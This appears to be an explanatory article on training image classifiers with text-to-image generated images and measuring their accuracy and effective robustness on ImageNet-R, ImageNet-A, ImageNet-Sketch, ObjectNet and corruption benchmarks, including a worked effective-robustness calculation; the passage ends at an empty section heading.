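# How classifiers trained on generated images perform on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and corruption benchmarks

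## The test sets and how a classifier is trained on generated images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "Persian cat". Engineers normally train one on photographs that people have labelled. Around 2022, text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture, became another source of training data. Researchers repeatedly give the model the name of a class and keep the images it produces. To find out whether these images make a good classifier, they test it on real images, including some that differ systematically from the photographs in ordinary training sets, a difference usually called distribution shift.

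The results vary a great deal with the kind of distribution shift. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) added 1.3 million generated images to the 1.3 million photographs of the standard training set. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on sketches and on artistic renditions (paintings, toys, sculptures and the like), but by only about one point on photographs of household objects in odd positions. Training on generated images alone gave 3.3% accuracy on badly corrupted photographs, compared with 20.5% for a model trained only on real photographs. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) also trained classifiers on generated images alone. In its 100-class experiment, several of these classifiers beat a model trained on real photographs when tested on drawings, but none matched it on a set of hard natural photographs. These differences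 may come partly from how the training images are generated and partly from how people built the test sets.

### The classifier and ImageNet

A modern classifier has an encoder, which turns the pixels of an image x into a list of numbers, z = f(x), and a final layer, which turns z into a probability for each class. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them batch by batch to raise the probability of the correct label on the training images. Many of the experiments use a ResNet, a type of convolutional network from 2015, often the 50-layer version, ResNet-50.

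The standard training set, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 more for validation. Each class is an entry in WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and some classes are very similar, such as Norfolk terrier and Norwich terrier. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that ImageNet's makers told annotators to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings, though a few classes, such as triceratops, contain many renditions anyway.

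The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice is the correct class. For N test images,

accuracy = (number of images whose first choice is correct) / N.

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy. In the comparison by Sariyildiz and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.1% on the validation photographs, and one with a more careful training recipe gets 80.1%. Classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs tend to do better on shifted ones, so some papers also report effective robustness. This is the accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy expected of a standard model that is equally good on ordinary photographs.

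Training on all of ImageNet-1K dozens of times takes a lot of compute, so many of the experiments use a 100-class subset called ImageNet-100. The classes in this subset can differ between papers. *Fake it till you make it* uses randomly chosen classes with 126,689 training photographs, while Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, took every tenth class in WordNet order. ImageNet-100 is also easier than the full dataset, and a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs reaches 87.4% on it. Scores from 100-class and 1,000-class experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

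### From a class name to a labelled picture

Most of the first experiments used early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model from 2022 trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the web. Sariyildiz and colleagues used version 1.4, and Bansal and Grover used version 1.5. Both are old by 2026 standards, but the basic procedure works with any text-to-image model.

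To generate a training image, the experimenter puts the class name into a prompt. The simplest prompt is the class name alone. A prompt template is a fixed sentence with a slot for the name, such as "a photo of a {class}". Bansal and Grover used 80 templates borrowed from the work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Thirty-four of them describe something other than an ordinary photograph, such as a tattoo, an origami figure, a plushie, a cartoon or a sketch. Others describe poor photographs, including "a blurry photo of a {class}" and "a jpeg corrupted photo of a {class}". A training set made this way contains a lot of the material that ImageNet's makers tried to keep out.

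A text encoder then turns the prompt into numbers, and the diffusion process starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image. A neural network removes a little of the noise at each step, commonly for 50 steps, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so one template can yield any number of images. At every step the network makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

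estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt).

The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 only the prompted estimate remains. Larger values make the images match the prompt more closely but reduce their variety. Stable Diffusion's default is 7.5, which gives crisp images that look rather alike, typically with the object large and in the middle. Sariyildiz and colleagues also tried a value of 2. Those images looked slightly worse but were more varied, and they made better training data.

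Each generated image is labeled with the class named in its prompt, whatever the image shows. In ImageNet, a papillon is a small spaniel, but Stable Diffusion produced butterflies when given only the word "papillon". "Green mamba" produced some cars as well as snakes, and "walking stick", an insect in ImageNet, produced some canes. Adding the WordNet definition or the name of the parent category to the prompt fixed many of these errors but introduced a few new ones. For example, the parent category of "shih-tzu" is "toy dog", and many of the resulting images showed toys.

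The overall rate of such errors is uncertain. Bansal and Grover showed 20 graduate students 40 images from ten classes, some real and some generated. The students found the intended class 96% of the time in real photographs and 86% of the time in images generated from class names. With so few images, the 86% is only a rough guide, but a label error rate of several per cent seems likely.

Training can then run as it would with photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues generated as many images per class as the real dataset has, and used the same network and settings for both. Augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring of training pictures, mattered far more for generated images. A stronger augmentation recipe raised the accuracy of their ImageNet-100 model trained on real images from 86.6% to 87.4%. For the model trained on generated images, it raised accuracy on real photographs from 28.4%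 to 43.1%. Two papers that use different augmentation can therefore report very different results from much the same generated images.

In generated-only training, the classifier learns from generated images alone, while in mixed training it learns from real and generated images together. Generated-only training is the purer test of what the generated images contain, although real images still influence the classifier indirectly because the generator learned from them. Sariyildiz and colleagues describe generated-only training as a kind of distillation, in which knowledge passes from the generator to the classifier through the images. Mixed training is closer to what a practitioner would do, since someone with 1.3 million labelled photographs would use them. However, adding an equal number of generated images doubles the training set and, with the same number of passes through the data, also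 doubles the number of training steps. A fair comparison has to rule out the possibility that any gain came from more training alone.

### What the test sets contain

All the test sets below consist of real images, or of real photographs that a program has altered. None has generated images in it.

| Test set | Images | Classes | What differs from ImageNet | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
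| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 in the usual version | 1,000 | New photographs, same collection method | How easy the selected photographs are |
| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches | Drawing style, level of detail, pose |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions | Mix of styles in each class, pose, background |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | The reason each photograph is hard |
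| ObjectNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 usable | 313, of which 113 shared | Background, rotation and viewpoint | Lighting, clutter, colour and shape of the object |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 photographs in 75 altered versions | 1,000 | Computed noise, blur, weather and digital damage | Distance from the camera, realism |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Altered validation photographs | 1,000 | Blur and fog that depend on distance | Errors in the estimated distance |

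ImageNet-V2 is a mild test. Its makers repeated the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as they could, but many kinds of classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. A later reanalysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, attributed most of that loss to statistical bias in how the images were selected and estimated the corrected drop at 3.6%. The set comes in three versions of 10,000 images each. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the "matched-frequency" version, as do Bansal and Grover. ImageNet-V2 is a useful baseline here because a change in training data that improves accuracy on drawings should at least not reduce it on new, ordinary photographs.

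ImageNet-Sketch differs much more from the training photographs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limited the search to black-and-white pictures, and deleted irrelevant results by hand. They aimed for 50 images in each of the 1,000 classes. When too few remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes have fewer distinct drawings than the image count suggests. The sketches lack both colour and most surface texture, so one cannot tell from a low score which of the two a classifier was relying on.

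ImageNet-R is broader, with 30,000 images of 200 classes, mostly from Flickr, found by searching for each class name together with a style word, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Crowd workers kept the images that matched, and graduate students checked the labels. The classes were chosen partly by how easy it was to find renditions of them, which are more common for strawberries than for radiators, and partly to avoid near-identical classes that annotators would confuse. The set also includes the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, except for mirrored duplicates and some faulty images, so gains on the two sets are not independent evidence.

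Hendrycks and colleagues list fifteen of the style words used to search for ImageNet-R images, including "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". Every word on that list except "graphics" and "pattern" has a close counterpart among the 80 prompt templates that Bansal and Grover gave to Stable Diffusion. Their generated training images and the ImageNet-R test images therefore came from similar lists of styles. This makes the improvement on ImageNet-R less surprising, though not spurious, and it means that "robustness to renditions" in such an experiment comes partly from training on renditions.

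ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because they are difficult for classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran ten crops of each through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They discarded an image if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They then limited each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, to 15 images and picked clear, single-class photographs by hand. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the limit on confusions reduced those to 1,452, and hand selection left 80. The students who selected the photographs could label about 90% of the final set correctly.

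An ordinary ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A because of how the photographs were filtered, which complicates any comparison with a ResNet-50 trained on something else. The test set also doesn't vary one factor while holding the others fixed. Some photographs have misleading backgrounds, some have unusual colours, and some show the object in an unfamiliar setting, such as an alligator swimming. A score on ImageNet-A averages over these difficulties in unknown proportions.

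To build ObjectNet, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) set out to collect photographs with random backgrounds, object rotations and camera viewpoints, so that a classifier could not rely on patterns such as chairs usually standing upright in living rooms. They recruited crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned each worker an object, one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, and showed the required pose as an animated box over the phone's camera view. Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. The accuracy of classifiers trained on ImageNet fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on ObjectNet.

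The method limits ObjectNet to things that a person can pick up and turn over indoors. It has no large or fixed objects and no animals, though ImageNet has many animals. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) counts 18,574 images in those classes, so the usable test set is much smaller than the full dataset. Barbu and colleagues say that the objects are mostly central and the backgrounds often uncluttered. The later paper finds several objects in a typical scene and more clutter than in ImageNet, which might account for some of the lost accuracy, separately from any effect of unusual poses.

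ImageNet-C offers the tightest control of all, since every image in it is an ImageNet validation photograph plus one computed change. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
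- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. Later papers sometimes count 19 types, because the original authors supplied one spare for each group. Their own score for a corruption c adds up a model's error rates E over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

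CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [E_AlexNet(1,c) + … + E_AlexNet(5,c)].

The mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. Other papers report plain accuracy on the corrupted images, or relative corruption accuracy, which is average accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Relative figures favour classifiers with low clean accuracy, which have less accuracy to lose, so they need to be read alongside clean accuracy.

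Severity matters as much as the choice of score. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering the internal representations of vision models, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object altogether. The figures of 20.5% and 3.3% near the start of this section come from severity 5 alone. They show a real difference between two classifiers, but on images that are barely recognisable.

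Hendrycks and Dietterich also discourage training on the corruptions in the test. It is debatable whether a prompt for "a jpeg corrupted photo" breaks that rule. Such prompts evidently did not help much, since the classifier that scored 3.3% had the resulting images in its training set.

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but a program that adds fog or blur to a flat photograph has no information about distance. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduced corruptions that take the geometry of the scene into account. ImageNet photographs come without depth measurements, so the paper used a separate model, MiDaS, to estimate depth, and computed fog, near focus and far focus from those estimates. ImageNet-3DCC consists of the ImageNet validation photographs with such corruptions applied. Where MiDaS estimates depth incorrectly, the fog appears in the wrong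 place.

Performance on computed corruptions only partly predicts performance on the other test sets. Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on randomly assembled sets of 18 corruptions, drawn evenly from six categories, and compared this with the losses on natural test sets. The average correlation was 0.80 for ObjectNet, 0.73 for ImageNet-A and 0.71 for ImageNet-R. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation between models. A training method could therefore help on renditions and hurt on noise, whether or not it uses generated images.

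### Scoring on part of the classes

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a classifier trained on all 1,000 can label an image as something outside the test. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the standard practice of restricting predictions to the 200 classes and using accuracy on validation photographs from those classes as the clean baseline. The 200 classes are easier than average, so a baseline from the full validation set would make the drop on ImageNet-R look much smaller than it is. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50 gets 92.1% on the validation photographs from the 200 classes, far above its accuracy on all 1,000, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R.

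The problem is worse when the classifier covers only 100 classes. In Bansal and Grover's ImageNet-100 experiments, 19 of the 100 classes occurred in ImageNet-R and 13 in ObjectNet. ObjectNet averages about 164 images per shared class, so the 13 classes contain roughly 2,100 photographs, and each class accounts for about 8% of the score. If Stable Diffusion generated bad or unusually good images of one of these classes, the score could change by several points.

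The measured gain on ObjectNet may depend on how many classes are tested. In Bansal and Grover's experiments, adding an equal number of generated images raised accuracy from 42.3% to 47.5% on the 13 classes, but by only about one point on the 113 classes available to the full ImageNet-1K models. The experiments also differ in training set size, and a network trained on 130,000 photographs probably has more to gain from extra data than one trained on 1.3 million. Bansal and Grover say that trends on ImageNet-100 resemble those on ImageNet-1K. On ObjectNet, accuracy rises in both cases, but by different amounts. Where both figures exist, the one from 113 classes deserves more weight.

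## Effective robustness and when it can be trusted

A model trained only on generated images usually recognises far fewer ordinary photographs than one trained on real images. This makes its scores on shifted test sets hard to interpret, because accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R depends on both how good the classifier is in general and how well its ability carries over to unfamiliar images.

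*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on shifted images, but it loses 14 points compared with the first model's 5. To say which is more robust, we need to know how accurate a standard model with 90% accuracy on ordinary images would be on shifted ones.

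### The baseline line

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of the models, 78 were standard, meaning they were trained only on the ImageNet-1K training set and without any technique designed to add robustness. When shifted accuracy is plotted against ordinary accuracy, the standard models fall close to a single line, from AlexNet to much more accurate later models. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 (rounded) for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

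The line is straightest on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with logit(p) = ln(p/(1−p)). This stretches the two ends of the range. The step from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is nearly twice as long as the step from 50% to 60%. The inverse function, expit(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number back into an accuracy between 0 and 100%. For a model with ordinary accuracy x,

expected shifted accuracy = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

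effective robustness = observed shifted accuracy − expected shifted accuracy.

The slope w and intercept b come from a regression on the standard models alone, so a standard model should have an effective robustness of about zero. For a test set with fewer classes than ImageNet, x covers only those classes.

Effective robustness would be of little use as a measure if each cause of low ordinary accuracy produced a different line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) examined this with more than 3,000 trained models, most of them on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of very small pictures. Varying the models' size and settings, stopping training early, and training on as little as 1% of the data all moved models along the line but not off it (R² = 0.99 in each case). Taori and colleagues likewise found no change in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 when they cut the ImageNet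 training set by factors of up to 32. So too little training on real photographs does not in itself produce effective robustness, at least on these test sets.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with its centre at μ or −μ. The shift multiplies the centres by α, displaces them in a random direction, and multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

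Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which behaves much like the logit. The error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The result can fail if extra training data carry information about the direction of the shift, and a classifier trained on such data can then land above the line. Generated sketches in a training set are plausibly data of this kind when the test consists of sketches.

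### A worked example on sketches

The scores below are from the 1,000-class comparison by Sariyildiz and colleagues.

| ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Logit | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-trained, ordinary recipe | 76.1% | 1.1582 | 24.1% | −1.1472 |
| Real-trained, more careful recipe | 80.1% | 1.3926 | 29.2% | −0.8857 |
| Generated-only | 42.9% | −0.2859 | 16.6% | −1.6142 |

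The line through the two real-trained models has

w = (−0.8857 + 1.1472) / (1.3926 − 1.1582) ≈ 1.116

b = −1.1472 − 1.116 × 1.1582 ≈ −2.44.

For the generated-only model, the expected sketch accuracy is

expit(1.116 × (−0.2859) − 2.44) = expit(−2.76) ≈ 6.0%.

The model scores 16.6%, so its effective robustness is about 10.6 points. The logit scale is essential here because a straight line through the raw percentages would give an impossible expected accuracy of −18%. Some published effective-robustness scores for mixed training nevertheless imply negative expected accuracies.

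The generated-only model is still less accurate on sketches than either of the others. To account for this, Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which is the changed model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the original model's. With the ordinary real-trained ResNet-50 as the original, relative robustness is 16.6 − 24.1 = −7.5 points. A useful change in training should make both quantities positive. Training only on generated images does not, so a real-trained model from this table is still the better choice for classifying sketches.

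A line through two points is only an illustration. It fits both points perfectly, so its error can't be estimated from them. Here it is also extrapolated from two models whose ordinary accuracies differ by four percentage points to a model 33 percentage points below the weaker one. If the second real-trained model had scored 27.2% on sketches instead of 29.2%, the expected accuracy would be 10.4% and the effective robustness 6.2 percentage points. If it had scored 31.2%, they would be 3.4% and 13.2 percentage points. A proper baseline needs dozens of standard models, including some with ordinary accuracy near 43%.

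Another approach is to compare versions of models saved during training when their ordinary accuracies match, which avoids most of the extrapolation. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) does this with vision transformers trained on ImageNet-100. In the sketch example, one could save a ResNet-50 trained on real images when it reaches 42.9% on ImageNet and test it on the sketches. The result would still depend somewhat on the training schedule, but it would replace the predicted 6.0% with a measurement.

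The same paper defines "effective robustness" as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes that this differs from the usual definition. By this ratio, the generated-only model scores 0.39 and the real-trained models score 0.32 and 0.36, a much less dramatic gap. The ratio doesn't fully correct for ordinary accuracy, because it changes along the baseline line. A standard model with 42.9% ordinary accuracy would have an expected ratio of only 0.14. Scores based on different definitions are not comparable, even when papers call them both effective robustness.

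### Where the line bends or scatters

ImageNet-A was filtered against a ResNet-50, so models with lower ImageNet accuracy than that network score close to chance, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above that point, Taori and colleagues found that each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so they fit the line in two pieces that meet at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Most models trained only on generated images fall on the flat piece, where expected and observed accuracy are both close to zero. Effective robustness is nearly useless there, since a poor model has almost no room to fall below the line.

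The line is also less reliable for low-accuracy models on ObjectNet. Miller and colleagues added some older kinds of classifier to the ImageNet comparison, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods working on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. These fell near the line on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 trained only on generated images is a very different kind of classifier, so these results don't show how large the error would be for it. They do make extrapolating the line to 43% easier to defend on ImageNet-Sketch than on ObjectNet.

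For computed corruptions, how well the line fits depends on the corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.99 for fog but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images, R² rose to 0.93. The trends were more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10, but a single line fitted to average corruption accuracy could still hide a poor fit on noise.

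Controlling for ordinary accuracy also weakens the link between robustness to corruptions and robustness to other shifts. Laugros and colleagues measured robustness by loss of accuracy and found a correlation of 0.71 between corruptions and ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues used effective robustness for both, with a larger set of models, and found a correlation of only 0.35. For ImageNet-V2, the correlation was 0.24. A model's effective robustness to corruptions is therefore weak evidence of its effective robustness on other test sets.

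### Models trained on other data

The standard models have an advantage on the ImageNet validation set because its photographs come from the same source as their training images. A model trained on something else lacks this advantage, so its ImageNet accuracy will understate its general ability. The line will then predict a low accuracy under distribution shift, and the model will look robust.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of in-distribution test set can reverse which models appear more robust. The paper compares ImageNet-trained models with models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. With the same models and the same ImageNet-V2 scores, the YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when in-distribution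 accuracy (x) was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when it was measured on held-out YFCC pictures.

Their solution is to use two home tests at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one and y its accuracy on the other,

expected shifted accuracy = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

This makes the baseline a plane instead of a line. To fit it, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset separately and on mixtures in various proportions. The captioned collections had no class labels, so they made the second home test by matching captions to ImageNet class names. The table gives their results for 14 models trained on LAION-15M, a collection of captioned web pictures. The R² values are for the fit to all 107 models, including the ImageNet-trained and mixed ones.

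| Shifted test set | Effective robustness, one home test | Effective robustness, two home tests | R², one home test | R², two home tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 | – | – |

The apparent robustness of the LAION models disappears on average, and most of the change comes from renditions and sketches. The one-test figures use a line fitted to all 107 models, so the ImageNet-trained models average −5.05. The LAION models would have looked even more robust if the line had been fitted to the ImageNet-trained models alone, as in the original definition.

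Adding a variable to a regression always improves the fit to the same models, so Shi and colleagues also tested models that were not used in the fit. For LAION-trained models downloaded from the OpenCLIP project, adding the second home test reduced average effective robustness from 22.59 points to 1.30. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.80 to 7.49, which is still a noticeable advantage on renditions. The second home test clearly explains most of the original gap, though not necessarily all of it.

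The implications for robustness are less clear. A large web collection probably contains drawings, and so would a home test taken from it. Controlling for accuracy on that test would then partly remove the benefit of having learned from drawings. Taori and colleagues report a related problem with their largest gain on ImageNet-R, 29.1 points of effective robustness, because the extra images used to train that model may include renditions. Whether this counts as robustness depends on the question. The source of the ability matters to a researcher asking whether a model copes with unfamiliar kinds of images, but not to a user who wants a classifier for drawings.

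### Generated images as a home test

The in-distribution test for a classifier trained only on generated images would be new images from the same generator and prompts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on such images for 13 ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained on 100,000 images in 200 classes from a different text-to-image model released between 2022 and 2025. The classifier trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images scored 79.6% on new images from that generator and 45.5% on real photographs. The corresponding scores were 95.5% and 19.3% for Flux-dev, from 2024, and 97.9% and 9.9% for Qwen-Image, from 2025.

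Gaps this large could reverse the conclusion of the sketch example. If the generated-only model scored 80% on new generated images, using that figure in the formula instead of 42.9% would give an expected sketch accuracy of about 29%, and the effective robustness would change from +10.6 points to −12.5. The −12.5 is probably too low, because generated images tend to be easier to classify than photographs. The original +10.6 is probably too high, because it is based only on the model's accuracy on images unlike those it was trained on.

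The two-test formula, the obvious remedy, assumes that the two home tests are closer to each other than to the shifted test set. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, give reasons to doubt this for generated images. They recreated photographs of eight ImageNet classes with four recent generators, and a neural network could tell the real and generated versions apart almost perfectly. They also trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with wrong ones. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images, but it was 99.25% on real ones. Normal training would almost certainly not produce such a classifier, but its existence means that a high score on generated images cannot guarantee anything about performance on real ones.

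In normal training, the two scores are related when the generator stays the same. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network architectures on images from each generator and found that error on generated images predicted error on real photographs, with an R² of up to 0.92. The relationship looks quite different across generators. In Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results, the five classifiers with the highest home accuracy, all above 95%, scored at most 22.1% on real photographs. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 classifier scored best on real photographs, although its home accuracy was lower than most. High home accuracy seems to partly reflect how uniform a generator's images are. A single plane for all generators would probably fit badly, so fitting a separate one for each generator looks more promising.

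These two experiments used only ordinary photographs as the in-distribution test, so they cannot show how much of the 10.6-point advantage on sketches would remain if generated images were added as a second in-distribution test. Finding out would require testing many classifiers, each on real photographs, new generated images and sketches. Some would be trained on real images, some on images from one generator, and some on mixtures of the two. If some of the generated test images were prompted as sketches, the researchers would also need to report results without them.

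When a model is trained on both real and generated images, the ImageNet validation set matches the real part of its training data. This makes effective robustness based on ImageNet accuracy easier to defend than it is for models trained only on generated images.

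## Experiments that train only on generated images

The most direct test of generated images as training data is to replace every photograph in the training set with a generated image and change nothing else. Sariyildiz and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, first for the 100 classes of ImageNet-100 and then for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Later researchers generated far more images than ImageNet contains to test whether a larger training set could make up for the shortcomings of generated images.

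### A generated copy of ImageNet-100

For the 100-class experiment, Sariyildiz and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on the real photographs and others on generated sets of the same size, each for 100 passes through the data. Some prompts were just the class name, while others added its WordNet definition or parent category. Another version also placed the object "inside" one of 365 kinds of scene. The table shows top-1 accuracy on real test images.

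| Training images (ImageNet-100) | Guidance scale | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 87.4% | 39.1% | 58.4% | 25.6% |
| Class name | 7.5 | 43.1% | 29.9% | 51.7% | 8.8% |
| Class name | 2 | 63.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 13.7% |
| Name and definition | 2 | 64.8% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 14.0% |
| Name, parent category and scene | 2 | 63.1% | 38.7% | 64.0% | 21.9% |
| Name and definition, 50 times as many images | 2 | 73.3% | 42.0% | 59.4% | 17.1% |

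When the training images were generated from class-name prompts with a guidance scale of 2, the model trained only on them scored almost 24 points lower on ordinary photographs than the model trained on real images. But it scored 2.7 points higher on sketches and 5.8 points higher on renditions. On ImageNet-A, its score was only about half that of the model trained on real images.

Generating 50 times as many images improved accuracy on every test set, but the gains were uneven. Accuracy on sketches rose from 33.8% to 40.0% with ten times as many images, fell to 38.4% with twenty times, and reached 42.0% with fifty times. This dip suggests that differences of one or two points between these models mean little.

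On ImageNet-A, the model trained on the largest set had a top-1 accuracy 8.5 points below that of the real-trained model. Its top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the model's first five guesses, was 57.1% against 68.7%. These figures don't support the statement by Sariyildiz and colleagues that it "rivals" the real-trained model. The model trained on objects in varied scenes came closer, with 21.9% top-1 accuracy from one fiftieth of the images. Some ImageNet-A photographs are hard because of their settings, so varied backgrounds could plausibly help. However, ImageNet-A covers only some of the 100 classes, so this comparison uses a small part of an already small test set.

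### Why the advantage disappeared with 1,000 classes

On all 1,000 classes, the generated-only model was worse than the real-trained models on both sketches and renditions.

| Training images (ImageNet-1K) | ImageNet | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, ordinary recipe | 76.1% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| Real photographs, more careful recipe | 80.1% | 29.2% | 40.6% | 11.1% |
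| Generated, name and definition, guidance 2 | 42.9% | 16.6% | 26.3% | 3.6% |

ImageNet-A includes only photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies, so 3.6% is not a real improvement over 0.0%. The 11.1% from the more careful recipe is a better comparison.

The move from 100 to 1,000 classes explains only part of the reversal, because the prompt changed too. The 1,000-class model learned from images prompted with class names and definitions. With 100 classes, training on images from this prompt already gave lower scores than training on real photographs, by 5.3 points on sketches and 7.0 on renditions. With 1,000 classes, the gaps were 7.5 and 9.9 points compared with the ordinary recipe on real photographs. Moving to 1,000 classes with the same prompt therefore widened the gap by only two or three points, or by about seven if the comparison is with the more careful recipe. On these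 figures, the change of prompt accounts for between half and four fifths of the reversal.

Adding definitions to the prompts gave the best accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they are a reasonable choice for the full dataset. They seem to lower accuracy on renditions because they make the generated images more photographic. Given only the name "pirate ship", Stable Diffusion tended to produce illustrations. The images looked more natural after Sariyildiz and colleagues added the definition, "a ship that is manned by pirates". They found illustrations, graphics and paintings throughout their generated sets, and suggest that such images could make a classifier more robust to similar pictures. They did not count these images, though, so the size of this effect is unknown.

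The number of classes probably matters too, because a longer list contains more classes that look alike. Many ImageNet photographs of fiddler crabs show the male's single enlarged claw, but Stable Diffusion mostly generated generic crabs for both "fiddler crab" and "rock crab", with more variety of shape and colour than one species has. A generic crab is a good training image if the list includes only one kind of crab, but if it includes several, many of these images effectively have the wrong label. Sariyildiz and colleagues saw the same problem with many other animals and fungi, but less with dog breeds, perhaps because the web has so many pictures of dogs.

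Sariyildiz and colleagues also froze the 1,000-class model's encoder and trained a new final layer on real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 70.4%, compared with 75.8% for the encoder of the ordinary real-trained model under the same procedure. The encoder had therefore learned most of the features needed to tell the classes apart, but the original final layer's rule for turning them into labels carried over badly to real photographs. The 70.4% is not a result of generated-only training, since the new layer learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs. The experiment did not include sketches or renditions.

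Because generated images replaced the real ones one for one, a larger training set cannot explain any difference in scores. The 100-class experiment also used the same network and augmentation for both sets. The 1,000-class comparison is less controlled because it used existing models trained on real images with their own training recipes. In both experiments, many properties of the training images change at once, including the number of wrong labels, the variety of poses, the fine texture and the share of illustrations, so the overall scores cannot show how much each one matters.

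### Training on up to 64 million generated images

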